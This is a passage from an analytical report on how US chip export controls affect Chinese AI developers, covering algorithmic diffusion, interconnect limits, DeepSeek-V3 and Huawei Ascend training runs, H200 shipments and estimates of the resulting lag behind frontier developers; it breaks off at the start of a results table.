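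The Transformer fits both accounts. By Barnett's estimate, its inventors used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP and a machine less than a tenth as fast as a single H100, so they could have invented it under either cap. But those experiments couldn't have shown them how much it would help in a run a million times larger. A follower can often leave that expensive test to the leader, because once a leading developer has publicly built a large model with a method, everyone knows it works at scale.

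The experiments also need more compute each year, with about 2.5-fold annual growth among innovations that required a significant amount of training compute. If that trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP and around 1,000 H100s. A small laboratory would struggle to get that much compute, but a company with tens of thousands of older chips would not.

### How widely methods spread

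DeepSeek developed only 5 of the 17 innovations that Barnett catalogued for V3, and even that may overstate its share, since companies tend to cite their own work. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that Chinese frontier developers have mostly published openly, so American companies can also adopt their inventions, as Amodei expected.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate shared methods from private ones. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and fitted the equation

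ln(y / (1 − y)) = 0.79 × log10(C) + release period + developer + remainder

where y is the score and C is training compute. Since a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the left side, any other effect of 0.79 is worth the same as ten times the compute.

The release-period effect captures methods that everyone adopted. It raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold between periods whose midpoints are about 19 months apart, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. The developer effect captures whatever one company does consistently better, including using private data or a larger model as a teacher (distillation). Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. If distillation had transformed DeepSeek's training by early 2025, its advantage should have been larger, though many of the small developers probably distilled too.

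The least compute that any of the main developers used to score 15% on the test fell 50-fold. Measured on a logarithmic scale, shared and private methods contributed about equally to this fall, so a follower that knew only the shared methods would have missed about half of it. Yet two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by more than 40-fold, so a company's best methods don't reliably carry over even to its own next model.

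At the frontier, by contrast, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance to compute. They therefore doubt that any company or country can stay ahead without better access to it. But frontier compute probably grew less than their data suggest. The best model in their first period is a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, although OpenAI had already released the much stronger GPT-4. Measured from that Llama model to GPT-4.5, frontier compute appears to grow about 5,000-fold in two years.

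*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion for followers. It compares a leader whose training spending grows 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both have the same methods, data and chip prices. The difference between their losses grows at first, then shrinks because each further multiplication of compute lowers loss by less than the previous one. With the paper's main parameter values, the difference peaks at about 0.20 after 3.3 years and falls to 0.09 after ten.

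The lag in months never shrinks, though. On the same assumptions, the meek developer is 1.6 years behind when the difference in loss peaks and 4.8 years behind after a decade. The model's prediction that the lag will matter less holds only if small differences in loss stop mattering. Gundlach and colleagues doubt that they will in competitive settings, or for models trained with reinforcement learning or on data they generate themselves. Their evidence from released models is mixed. Models that cost little to run have been catching up with the best, but the gap between small and large models looks constant or growing.

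### Adjusting a and d

None of these studies measures d directly. Even without secrecy, d includes the time to train a model, perhaps three months. The table starts from an a of 10 at the leader's scale.

| Finding | Effect on the restricted developer's a | Effect on its d |
|---|---|---|
| Some methods need scale | Falls to about 7 with a third of the leader's compute, or 5 with a tenth | None |
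| Public datasets keep improving | Holds up, and may rise for small runs | Close to the time needed to train a model |
| Leaders keep methods and data private | About 3 if half of the logarithmic gain never reaches it | Longer by however long the secret lasts |
| Followers can distil leaders' models | Much higher, but only up to the leader's level | For copied skills, the time needed to gather answers and train |
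| Many inventions need few chips | Lets it add methods of its own | Shorter where it invents a method independently |

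## Slower links between chips and how training adapts to them

A chip does no arithmetic while it waits for data from other chips. Slow links therefore lower utilisation, the share of a chip's rated speed that a training run uses. As a result, TPP understates the compute gap of a developer with poorly connected chips. The American export rule of 2022 relied on this effect when it let fast chips into China as long as their links were slow.

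### How chips share the work

No single chip can train a large model in a useful time. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, estimated that GPT-3 would have taken about 288 years on one V100, an Nvidia chip two generations older than the H100. Engineers divide the work among thousands of chips in four ways, and usually combine several of them:

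- By data: several copies of the model process different text. After each training step, the chips combine the corrections to the weights that each copy has produced, so that all copies stay identical.
- By layer: a model is a stack of layers, and each group of chips holds a few of them and passes its results to the next group.
- Within a layer: several chips hold parts of the same layer and must add up their partial results before the next layer can start.
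- By expert: in a mixture-of-experts model, different chips hold different sub-networks, and each token travels to the chips that hold its experts.

If a chip performs R operations a second and receives B bytes a second, it can do R/B operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. When the work requires fewer operations than that per byte received, the chip has to wait for data, and the exchanges between chips, rather than the arithmetic, limit the speed of training.

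An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its link speed of 900 GB/s counts both directions, so it can receive 450 GB/s from the other chips in its server. R/B is therefore about 2,200. Between servers, a typical network card delivers 50 GB/s to each chip, which raises R/B to about 20,000.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a simplified model to derive how much data each way of splitting training across chips moves. Dividing the amount of arithmetic by the amount of data moved, at two bytes per number, gives the formulas below. "Width" is the inner width of a layer. The example has layers 20,000 wide, experts 2,000 wide, eight layers in each group, eight chips sharing a layer, and 131,000 tokens per copy in each step.

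| How engineers split the work | Operations per byte received | Example |
|---|---|---|
| By layer | 3 × layers per group × width | 480,000 |
| By data | 1.5 × tokens per copy per step | 197,000 |
| By expert | 3 × width of one expert | 6,000 |
| Within a layer | 1.5 × width ÷ (chips sharing the layer − 1) | 4,300 |

Splitting a training run across chips by layer or by data works well over an ordinary network. Splitting the work within a layer requires the fast links inside a server. Processing more text per step doesn't ease that requirement, because the traffic between chips grows as fast as the arithmetic. Mixture-of-experts models with narrow experts need links nearly as fast.

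Developers arrange training around these slower links. Narayanan and colleagues split layers only among chips in the same server and ran the other exchanges between servers. Poor combinations of ways of splitting the work made training up to twice as slow, even on a fast network. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta took the same approach for its largest Llama 3 model. Meta processed about 131,000 tokens per copy of the model in each step, ten times as many as needed for a 50 GB/s network to keep up.

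### The limit on link speed

Nvidia kept the A800 and H800 outside the 2022 rule by cutting the speed of their links to 400 GB/s, below the limit of 600 GB/s. Both figures are totals for the two directions of transfer.

These cuts had very different effects. The A800 can do about 1,600 operations in the time it takes to receive one byte from another chip, while the H800 can do about 4,900. The figure for the unrestricted H100, then the best chip on the open market, is about 2,200, so the A800 had faster links relative to its speed than the H100 did.

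In the example above, eight H100s sharing a layer spend about half as long on communication as on arithmetic, while eight H800s spend 15% longer on communication than on arithmetic. The H800s take 15% longer than the H100s to finish the layer if the software can do both at once, and 42% longer if it has to alternate between them.

Link speed also matters more for some models than for others. Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, pointed out that older image-recognition networks do far more arithmetic on each piece of data than language models do, so slow links hardly affect them. They also noted that the American company Cerebras makes a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer, which can keep much of the traffic on the chip.

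When the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link test in October 2023, that change alone was enough to catch the A800 and H800, because both chips exceed the TPP limit of 4,800. Officials said the new performance-density threshold would catch them, Export Compliance Daily reported.

If the link limit had been the only restriction, it would have become more severe with each generation of chips. A B200 with its links cut to 400 GB/s could do about 11,000 operations for each byte sent over them, more than twice as many as the H800. Whether that would have held anyone back depends on how well engineers can work around slow links.

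### DeepSeek-V3 on H800s

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the total at 2.788 million chip-hours, of which pretraining took 2.664 million, or about 54 days. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The engineers first chose not to split individual layers across chips, because the H800's links make this inefficient. They divided the model into 16 groups of layers and spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. This put a heavy load on the network between servers. Communication took about as long as computation, so doing one after the other would have roughly halved training speed.

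Their main remedy was a schedule called DualPipe. It feeds text into the stack of layers from both ends, so that a chip can calculate for one batch while data for another is in transit. Nearly all the communication then takes place during calculation, but each chip has to store two copies of its share of the model.

DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four servers. Each token uses eight of a layer's 256 specialised experts, which could otherwise be on eight different servers. A token crosses the network once for each server and then travels over the faster links inside that server to the chips that hold its experts. Those internal links carry about 160 GB/s in practice, 3.2 times as much as the network.

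Finally, DeepSeek did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers and sent tokens to their experts in 8 bits, which halved that part of the traffic. The results came back in 16 bits to protect accuracy. In tests on two smaller models, 8-bit training changed the loss by less than 0.25%. But 8-bit arithmetic also doubles the chip's rated speed, which leaves less time to hide the remaining communication and so offsets part of the benefit for the slower links.

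### How much DeepSeek recovered

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) reports a utilisation of 43.7%, or 38.9% excluding arithmetic that the model doesn't strictly need. Meta reached 38 to 43% with Llama 3 on unrestricted H100s. The similarity is a little misleading because both companies measured against the chip's 16-bit speed, but DeepSeek did most of its work in 8 bits, at which the H800 is rated twice as fast. Against the 8-bit speed, DeepSeek's utilisation was about 22%. But Llama 3 is not a mixture-of-experts model, so it needs no traffic between experts.

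The time the H800s lost gives a better estimate of the remaining handicap. Communication occupied up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing cores, or about 15%. Chips were also idle for 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step while they waited for other layers. An H100 cluster with the same network would have had some of both losses.

The slowed links were probably not the bottleneck. According to the technical report, V3 sends each token to eight experts but could have sent it to as many as 13 with the same communication overhead. The network between servers was the tighter constraint, and it ran at 400 gigabits per second, the same speed Meta used.

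The H800's slower links therefore probably reduced this run's speed by at most a sixth, which would multiply the compute gap by 1.0 to 1.2. If the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year, a factor of 1.2 adds about 18 days to the follower's lag when a is 10, and 27 days when a is 3. Without any overlap, the factor of two would have added 2.3 and 3.3 months in those two cases. DeepSeek's methods removed at least three-quarters of that delay.

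The team did extensive engineering, including writing its own training framework and low-level communication code. Hopper chips keep only about 14 bits of precision when they add up 8-bit products. This caused errors of nearly 2% in one test, so the engineers moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. They also developed a compressed number format for sending data between chips. They found that it worked but abandoned it because converting the numbers could add 50 to 100% to the communication time.

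DeepSeek published the code for its expert communication and 8-bit arithmetic, so other restricted developers can skip part of this work and learn these methods with little delay.

They also inherit the design constraints. A developer who wants more experts per token, or experts chosen freely from every server, needs more bandwidth. In larger models, overlapping communication with arithmetic keeps delays near zero only if the two grow in proportion. DeepSeek has also not shown that its methods work equally well on tens of thousands of chips. Zhao and colleagues say that their network design could connect 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over two thousand.

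### Training with rare synchronisation

Other research reduces how often chips need to exchange data. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained copies of a language model on eight groups of chips with poor connections between them. Each group trained its copy alone for hundreds of steps, then the groups combined their changes to the weights and started again from the result. The final model was as good as one whose copies had synchronised after every step, and training it took 500 times less communication.

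DiLoCo doesn't seem to get worse as models grow, at least up to moderate sizes. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) fitted scaling laws to smaller runs and checked them on models with 4 and 10 billion parameters. DiLoCo reached a lower loss than ordinary data-parallel training on the same number of tokens, with over 100 times less traffic.

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic from splitting data across groups of chips, which was already the easier kind to handle. It doesn't reduce traffic between chips that share a layer, where the H800's slow links slow training most. Each group also needs enough memory and fast links to train a complete copy of the model. DiLoCo helps a restricted developer mainly by letting it combine clusters in different places, which also makes a training run harder to monitor.

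Newer methods relax the memory requirement. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained on 16 separate graphics cards connected by the internet. The training needed up to a third less communication than earlier decentralised methods. *Agora* (2026) splits a model by layer across machines connected by the internet, so no participant ever holds all of it. In 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, with machines joining and leaving throughout.

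The Agora run was 63% as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre. This has the same effect as multiplying the compute gap by 1.6, which adds 1.5 months to the lag when a is 10 and 2.2 months when a is 3. The loss is surprisingly small given that home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links inside a server.

The runs are still small. Agora's took about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, also trained over ordinary internet connections by unvetted volunteers. It performed about as well as some centrally trained models that were well behind the 2026 frontier. If it was trained on a trillion tokens, as the earlier 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 was, its training took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth of DeepSeek-V3's compute and less than a two-hundredth of the American threshold of 10^26.

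Nobody has shown that a training run at that threshold would lose only a third of its efficiency. But a national programme would be more likely to use a few large data centres with good connections between them, and training across those is easier than training across volunteers' graphics cards.

### Larger groups of fast-linked chips

These methods make slow links more tolerable, but fast links are also becoming more useful because the newest hardware connects more chips with them. Nvidia's usual Hopper server joins eight chips with fast links. Its GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system, joins 72, each of which can receive 900 GB/s from the others. DeepSeek spread its experts over 64 chips, which would fit in one NVL72. Tokens could then go to any expert over fast links, and the four-server restriction would be unnecessary. Huawei also builds systems that join many chips.

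The advantage of faster links may take a while to matter for pretraining. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that a three-month run on H100s with ordinary networks starts to lose significant utilisation above about 10^28 FLOP. With the fastest links then available between servers, a run could reach about 10^30 FLOP before this happens. They expected the largest runs to pass 10^28 FLOP around the end of 2027.

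The limit exists because, beyond a certain batch size, adding more text to each training step barely improves the step. Adding chips then leaves each one with less work, while the traffic per chip stays high. A developer who replaces 12,900 B200s with 93,000 A100s therefore reaches the limit at a lower level of training compute, and may need a longer run instead.

Reinforcement learning is more sensitive to slow links, because the model must write long answers before it can learn from them. A model writes one token at a time, and in a mixture-of-experts model every token must travel to its experts and back at each layer. Zhao and colleagues calculated V3's maximum possible speed. With 50 GB/s between chips, the transfers alone take 14.76 milliseconds per token, which limits the model to about 67 tokens a second. At 900 GB/s, the limit is about 1,200.

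These are theoretical maximum speeds, and real systems are slower. At those speeds, a 30,000-token answer would take seven and a half minutes on the slower network and 25 seconds on the faster one. DeepSeek partly compensates by having the model predict an extra token and check it, which makes generation 1.8 times as fast. Owners of newer systems can use the same technique.

Buying more of the older chips doesn't close this gap, because they can generate more answers at once but each answer takes as long as before. Developers can keep the chips busy by training on answers from a slightly older version of the model, though each round of learning still takes longer. The H200s that the US government began considering for export to China in January 2026 have the full 900 GB/s links, but these usually connect groups of only eight chips. The rule's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth don't account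 for the size of those groups.

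## Training runs on older and Chinese-made chips

Since October 2022, Chinese developers have trained models on whatever mix of chips they could buy, rent or make. Some had stocked up before the controls began. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, already had about 10,000 A100s. Nvidia sold Chinese developers H800s until late 2023 and then H20s, and a few companies received H200s in the summer of 2026. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand more chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

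Developers could also use American chips outside China. In December 2025, when McGuire was writing, US rules let Chinese companies rent American chips through cloud services but not own them. That was almost a year before the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) describes a possible loophole that may have let foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies obtain Blackwell chips. A developer with enough Blackwell chips would have no generation lag.

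### H200 licences and deliveries

Few H200s reached China in the months after the January 2026 rule made licences possible. By May, the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but Nvidia had delivered none. On July 14, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress there had been "minimal exports" so far.

As of August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Washington had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted them to keep the chips outside the mainland, to protect demand for domestic ones, and told them they could ship to Hong Kong. Hong Kong can't power the chips, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. At the end of August, Nvidia was still forecasting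 no data-centre revenue from China, according to Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026).

Even 10,000 H200s could repeat DeepSeek-V3's pretraining in about 11 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them nearly ten months at 40% utilisation, while the full 100,000 could finish it in a month.

### Why rated speed misleads

The compute that a training run actually gets is

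usable compute = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time spent making progress

TPP measures only a chip's rated speed. A training run also loses time when chips break down or software handles failures badly. Immature software lowers utilisation, as does too little memory, because a chip that can't store its intermediate results must recalculate them or fetch them from elsewhere. The formula also leaves out electrical power, which can limit the number of chips.

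DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although McGuire puts its TPP at 80% of the H200's, and the H100 and H200 have the same TPP. Press reports at the time described this as a test of running models. Training puts more strain on the software and the links between chips, so it can produce a larger shortfall.

### The H20

A chip's usefulness depends heavily on the task. The H20, for example, has less than a sixth of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads its memory about 20% faster.

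To generate one token, a chip must read every weight the model uses for it. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and takes part in two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. If it generates N answers at once, it can use each weight N times per read, so it does N operations per byte.

An H20 can do 148 trillion 16-bit operations and read 4 trillion bytes from memory each second, or 37 operations per byte. An H100 can do about 295 operations per byte. With fewer than 37 answers in progress at once, memory speed limits both chips and the H20 is faster. The H100 overtakes it at about 44 answers, and the gap then widens until the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

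In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert handles only a fraction of the answers. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to eight of 256 experts, so about 1,400 answers must be in progress for the average expert to process 44 at once. Long answers favour the H20 further, because the chip must keep rereading stored data about the text so far, and different answers can't share that data.

Pretraining is different because the whole text is already available, so a chip can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. Arithmetic speed then becomes the limit, and a developer needs 6.7 H20s to replace one H100. When Huawei's engineers simulated their own chips, they also found that, in most cases, arithmetic limited training and memory access limited running the model.

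Reinforcement learning combines the two kinds of work, because the model writes answers and its weights are then adjusted. If an H100 cluster spends 80% of its time writing answers, in small enough batches that memory is the limit, a developer needs 0.84 H20s to replace each H100 during the writing and 6.7 during the adjustment, for an average of 2.0 over the whole run. If writing takes only half the time, the average is 3.8. A chip that looks almost useless for pretraining can therefore be a reasonable choice for this later stage, which now takes much more of developers' effort than it did when Washington set the H20's limits in 2023.

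*LongStraw* (2026) ran reinforcement-learning steps on texts of more than 2 million tokens, using eight H20s for versions of Alibaba's Qwen and 32 for Z.ai's GLM. It tested whether such long texts would fit on a fixed number of chips and did not include a full training run.

### Huawei's Pangu models

In 2025, Huawei published the most detailed accounts of training on Chinese chips. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) describes a model that uses all of its 135 billion parameters for every token. Huawei trained it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. The training run comes to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the EU threshold and more than three times DeepSeek-V3's total.

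The links between servers carried 200 gigabits a second, half the speed of DeepSeek's and Meta's. Chips would have stood idle 30% of the time while waiting for other layers, but Huawei's engineers cut this to 7% by giving each chip several small groups of layers instead of one large one. Utilisation was then about 43%. Merging communication with arithmetic and other software changes raised it to over 52%, compared with Meta's 38 to 43% on H100s.

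The finished model scored 74.2% on graduate-level science questions, against 71.5% for DeepSeek-R1, and the two were within about a point of each other on mathematics and programming. Before reasoning training, the base model scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on most of the programming tests. Huawei ran these tests itself, but there is no sign that the Ascend chips made the model worse.

The chips' 64 gigabytes of memory suggest they were 910Bs. If so, each did about half as much useful arithmetic as an H100 at 40% utilisation. Based on rated speeds alone, matching one H100 would take 2.6 Ascends rather than about two.

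A model that uses all its parameters for every token suits these chips, but it needs more compute than a mixture-of-experts model to reach the same capability. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes a 718-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that Huawei trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's engineers used a simulator to compare about 10,000 possible model designs for the Ascend 910B. They chose wide layers because the chip does arithmetic quickly relative to the speed of its memory and links. To save memory on the chips, they moved some intermediate results to the servers' main memory and recalculated others.

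Utilisation still reached only 30%, up from 18.9% in an earlier version. Huawei judged the finished model comparable to DeepSeek-R1.

Huawei's model closely resembles DeepSeek-V3, with the same numbers of layers and experts, so the two training runs allow a direct comparison of the hardware. In pretraining, DeepSeek's H800s each processed about 1,540 tokens a second, and Huawei's chips each processed 243. At Huawei's rate, V3's pretraining would have taken its 6,000 chips 117 days, compared with 54 days on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. Allowing for Huawei's slightly larger model, DeepSeek got about six times as much work from each chip.

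Rated speed accounts for a factor of 2.6. The published utilisation figures, 30% against about 40%, account for another factor of 1.3. The rest may come from differences in how the two companies count arithmetic operations, or from Huawei using Ascend chips rated below the usual 910B. DeepSeek also gained from 8-bit arithmetic, which Huawei's chips of that period didn't support natively.

The first Pangu model gives a similar figure. It would have taken about 15 million 910B-hours to reach roughly the same capability as V3, 5.7 times the H800-hours used for V3's pretraining. The two companies used different data, so the comparison is loose, but avoiding a mixture-of-experts design doesn't seem to have saved Huawei any chips overall.

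### Models from 2026

Several developers have since said that they trained models entirely on Chinese chips. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026), Z.ai used only Ascend chips to train GLM-Image, an image generator it announced in January. The *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes another image generator, trained on 224 Hygon K100s. In theory, that cluster can do arithmetic about as fast as 44 H100s, and each K100 reads its memory at only 896 gigabytes a second, about a quarter of the H100's rate. The developers needed "substantial software engineering", with help from the supplier's engineers, to adapt their training code.

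Image generators are much smaller projects than leading language models, so LongCat-2.0, which the food-delivery company Meituan released on June 30, is a stronger test. Meituan trained it from scratch, whereas many earlier projects on Chinese chips continued training an existing model. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses about 48 billion for each token. Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, reports pretraining on more than 35 trillion tokens, which works out to about 10^25 FLOP.

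Meituan did not name its chip supplier, but *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company used Huawei's software for communication between chips. Many observers infer that the chips were Ascend 910Cs or something similar, according to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* in the newsletter xyzlabs.

Early failures were frequent enough to require a large engineering effort. 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, reports that automatic recovery and adding or removing chips during training cut the daily failure rate by more than 70%. The engineers also wrote operations that give identical results every time, to detect chips that were making errors. Better scheduling and memory use raised utilisation about 1.5-fold. The 50,000 chips eventually processed more than a trillion tokens a day, and Meituan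 says it never had to return to an earlier version of the model.

That throughput is low for so many chips, at about 230 tokens or 67 trillion operations a second per chip, around 8% of a 910C's rated speed. At the 30% utilisation that Huawei reached with Pangu Ultra MoE, about 14,000 910Cs could have processed a trillion tokens a day, and all of pretraining would have taken half a million chip-days. Meituan reports "millions of accelerator-days", which is much more consistent with 8% utilisation. Perhaps the chips were weaker than the 910C, or the total includes failed runs and tests. Taken at face value, the figures mean that Meituan needed about five chips for each H800 that DeepSeek would have used. At that pace, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy the whole cluster for almost a year.

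LongCat-2.0 was competitive with American models. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, it scored 59.5%, against 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, though Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. On graduate-level science questions, it scored below all the American models in Meituan's table. Meituan measured LongCat-2.0's scores itself and took most of the rival models' scores from their developers' reports.

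### DeepSeek's difficulties with Ascend

In August 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that DeepSeek had tried to train its next major model on Huawei's Ascend chips but run into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a successful training run. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascend chips for running the model.

DeepSeek seems to have divided the work the same way for V4, released in April 2026. Shen says V4-Pro, the largest version, used Chinese chips only to answer users' queries. Gordon (2026) reports in *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* that V4 had "full support" from Huawei chips, but that phrase doesn't establish which chips DeepSeek trained it on.

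A group that includes Huawei later used at least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to post-train V4-Pro, adjusting all of its 1.6 trillion parameters. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* traces the report to Shenzhen's city government. The work shows that these chips can hold and post-train a very large model. But DeepSeek had already pretrained the model, so the group avoided the part of training that takes the most computation.

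Software improved in the year or so between DeepSeek's failure and Meituan's success, and Meituan had far more chips to make up for low throughput. Neither company has published enough to show which mattered more.

### Chip speed and yearly output

By TPP, Huawei's 910B is a little better than Nvidia's A100 of 2020, and the 910C falls between the A100 and the H100 of 2022. McGuire notes that SMIC appears unable to get past the 7-nanometre process, which Nvidia last used for the A100. Huawei doesn't plan to release a chip that beats the H200 until the Ascend 960 in late 2027, by which time Nvidia expects to be selling chips two generations newer than the H200.

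Huawei has announced native 8-bit arithmetic for the Ascend 950 series, planned for 2026. The 950 could therefore be better than expected from its low TPP for a developer that trains with 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek does.

Estimates of Huawei's chip output in 2025 vary. The Commerce Department said 200,000 chips, while people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it lacked high-bandwidth memory. McGuire compared two scenarios for Huawei's output with Nvidia's expected output.

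| Year | Huawei, median | Huawei, aggressive | Nvidia | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 2.5% to 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 2% to 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 1% to 2% |

The aggressive scenario for 2025 is plausible if memory stops being the bottleneck. A 910C contains two dies, so 1.5 million dies would make 750,000 chips. Other Chinese suppliers add to the total. Cambricon hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026, though its best chip has only 80% of the A100's performance. By CSIS's count, all the AI chips in China amount to about a third of the American total, a ratio much more favourable to China than any comparison of new production.

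Huawei's share of world output also matters less for a single training run than for a national industry. The median estimate for 2025 is 400,000 chips, equivalent to 240,000 H100s at DeepSeek's 60% figure, or about 80,000 at the throughput Meituan reported. A 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,300 H100s, so one year's output could support two to eight such runs at once. Developers would have to take those chips from customers and experiments.

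### What Chinese developers say about the shortage

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical paper on V3.2, which McGuire cites, attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its using less training compute than the leading closed models. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research.

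These developers had little to gain at home by complaining, because Beijing was promoting domestic chips and admitting a need for American ones was awkward. Their accounts also fit the spending figures. According to McGuire, American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, mainly because the Chinese companies couldn't get enough chips to fill more buildings.

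Beijing is responsible for part of the shortage. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received only a tenth of the H200s the United States had allowed them to buy.

### Values of G

The table converts these cases into the compute gap, G. Each number is how many times as many chips, watts or dollars a training run needs on the restricted hardware. The comparisons with the B200 assume that developers use it as efficiently as they use the H100. The dollar figures use the same prices as the earlier chip comparison.

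| Hardware and evidence | Chips, against H100 | Chips, against B200 | Power, against B200 | Money, against B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, rated speed | 3.2 | 7.2 | 2.9 | – |
| H800, DeepSeek-V3 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 2.3 to 2.7 | 1.6 to 1.9 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| H200, rated speed | 1.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| H20, pretraining | 6.7 | 15 | 6.1 | – |
| H20, reinforcement learning with 80% writing | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.9 | – |
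| Ascend 910B, Pangu Ultra | 2.0 | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Ascend 910B, Pangu Ultra MoE | 6 | 14 | 5.5 | 6.2 |
| Ascend 910C, DeepSeek's test | 1.7 | 3.8 | – | – |
| Unnamed Chinese chip, LongCat-2.0 | 5 | 12 | – | – |

The LongCat-2.0 figures are probably too high, since Meituan reported a minimum throughput and may not have used all 50,000 chips at once. The first Pangu figures are too low for developers who want the most capable model from a given amount of arithmetic, because they would choose a mixture of experts. For a large modern language model on Chinese chips, a gap of 10 to 14 against the B200 is therefore more realistic than the 4 or 5 in the rows with smaller gaps.

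Which column applies depends on what the developer lacks. China has plenty of electricity and its largest technology companies have money, so they are usually limited by the number of chips. Most leading Chinese developers still pretrain on Nvidia chips, as DeepSeek apparently did for V4. The H800 and H200 rows describe these developers more accurately, provided they can get enough of those chips.

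## How long the delay is, and whether the record agrees

With middle values for every input, a developer one chip generation behind trails the leader by about 4.6 months. Older chips account for 2.7 of those months, and learning new methods late accounts for the rest. The erosion time for the same hardware gap is 4.3 months. Earlier sections gave ranges for algorithmic progress, the compute gap and the delay in learning methods, so the only input that still needs a range is s, the growth of leaders' training compute.

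### How fast leaders' training compute grows

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of many of the models in its capability index. It puts GPT-4, from March 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, at 5 × 10^26, which is growth of 3.9-fold a year. The rate from GPT-4 to Grok 3, which xAI announced in February 2025, is 4.3-fold. McGuire's rate for the period since 2018 was 4.2-fold.

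OpenAI's training compute grew much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about three times GPT-4's figure after almost two and a half years, or 1.6-fold growth a year. Since GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4, it is unclear which company was "the leader". This report uses a middle value of 4 because the longer record supports it and OpenAI's slower growth seems to have ended in early 2026. This is the weakest of the four inputs because Epoch AI labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and these estimates stop at the end of 2025.

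### The estimate for one generation

A developer with Blackwell chips has 1.6 times the compute of one with Hopper chips if electricity limits both, and 2.3 times if the number of chips does. The gap reaches 3.5 times if money is the limit and the Hopper chips also have slowed links, like the H800. The follower might learn new methods immediately, three months later (the time it takes to train a model), or six months later if leaders guard their secrets well.

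No published source gives the results below. They are an original calculation from the two formulas.

| | Low | Middle | High |
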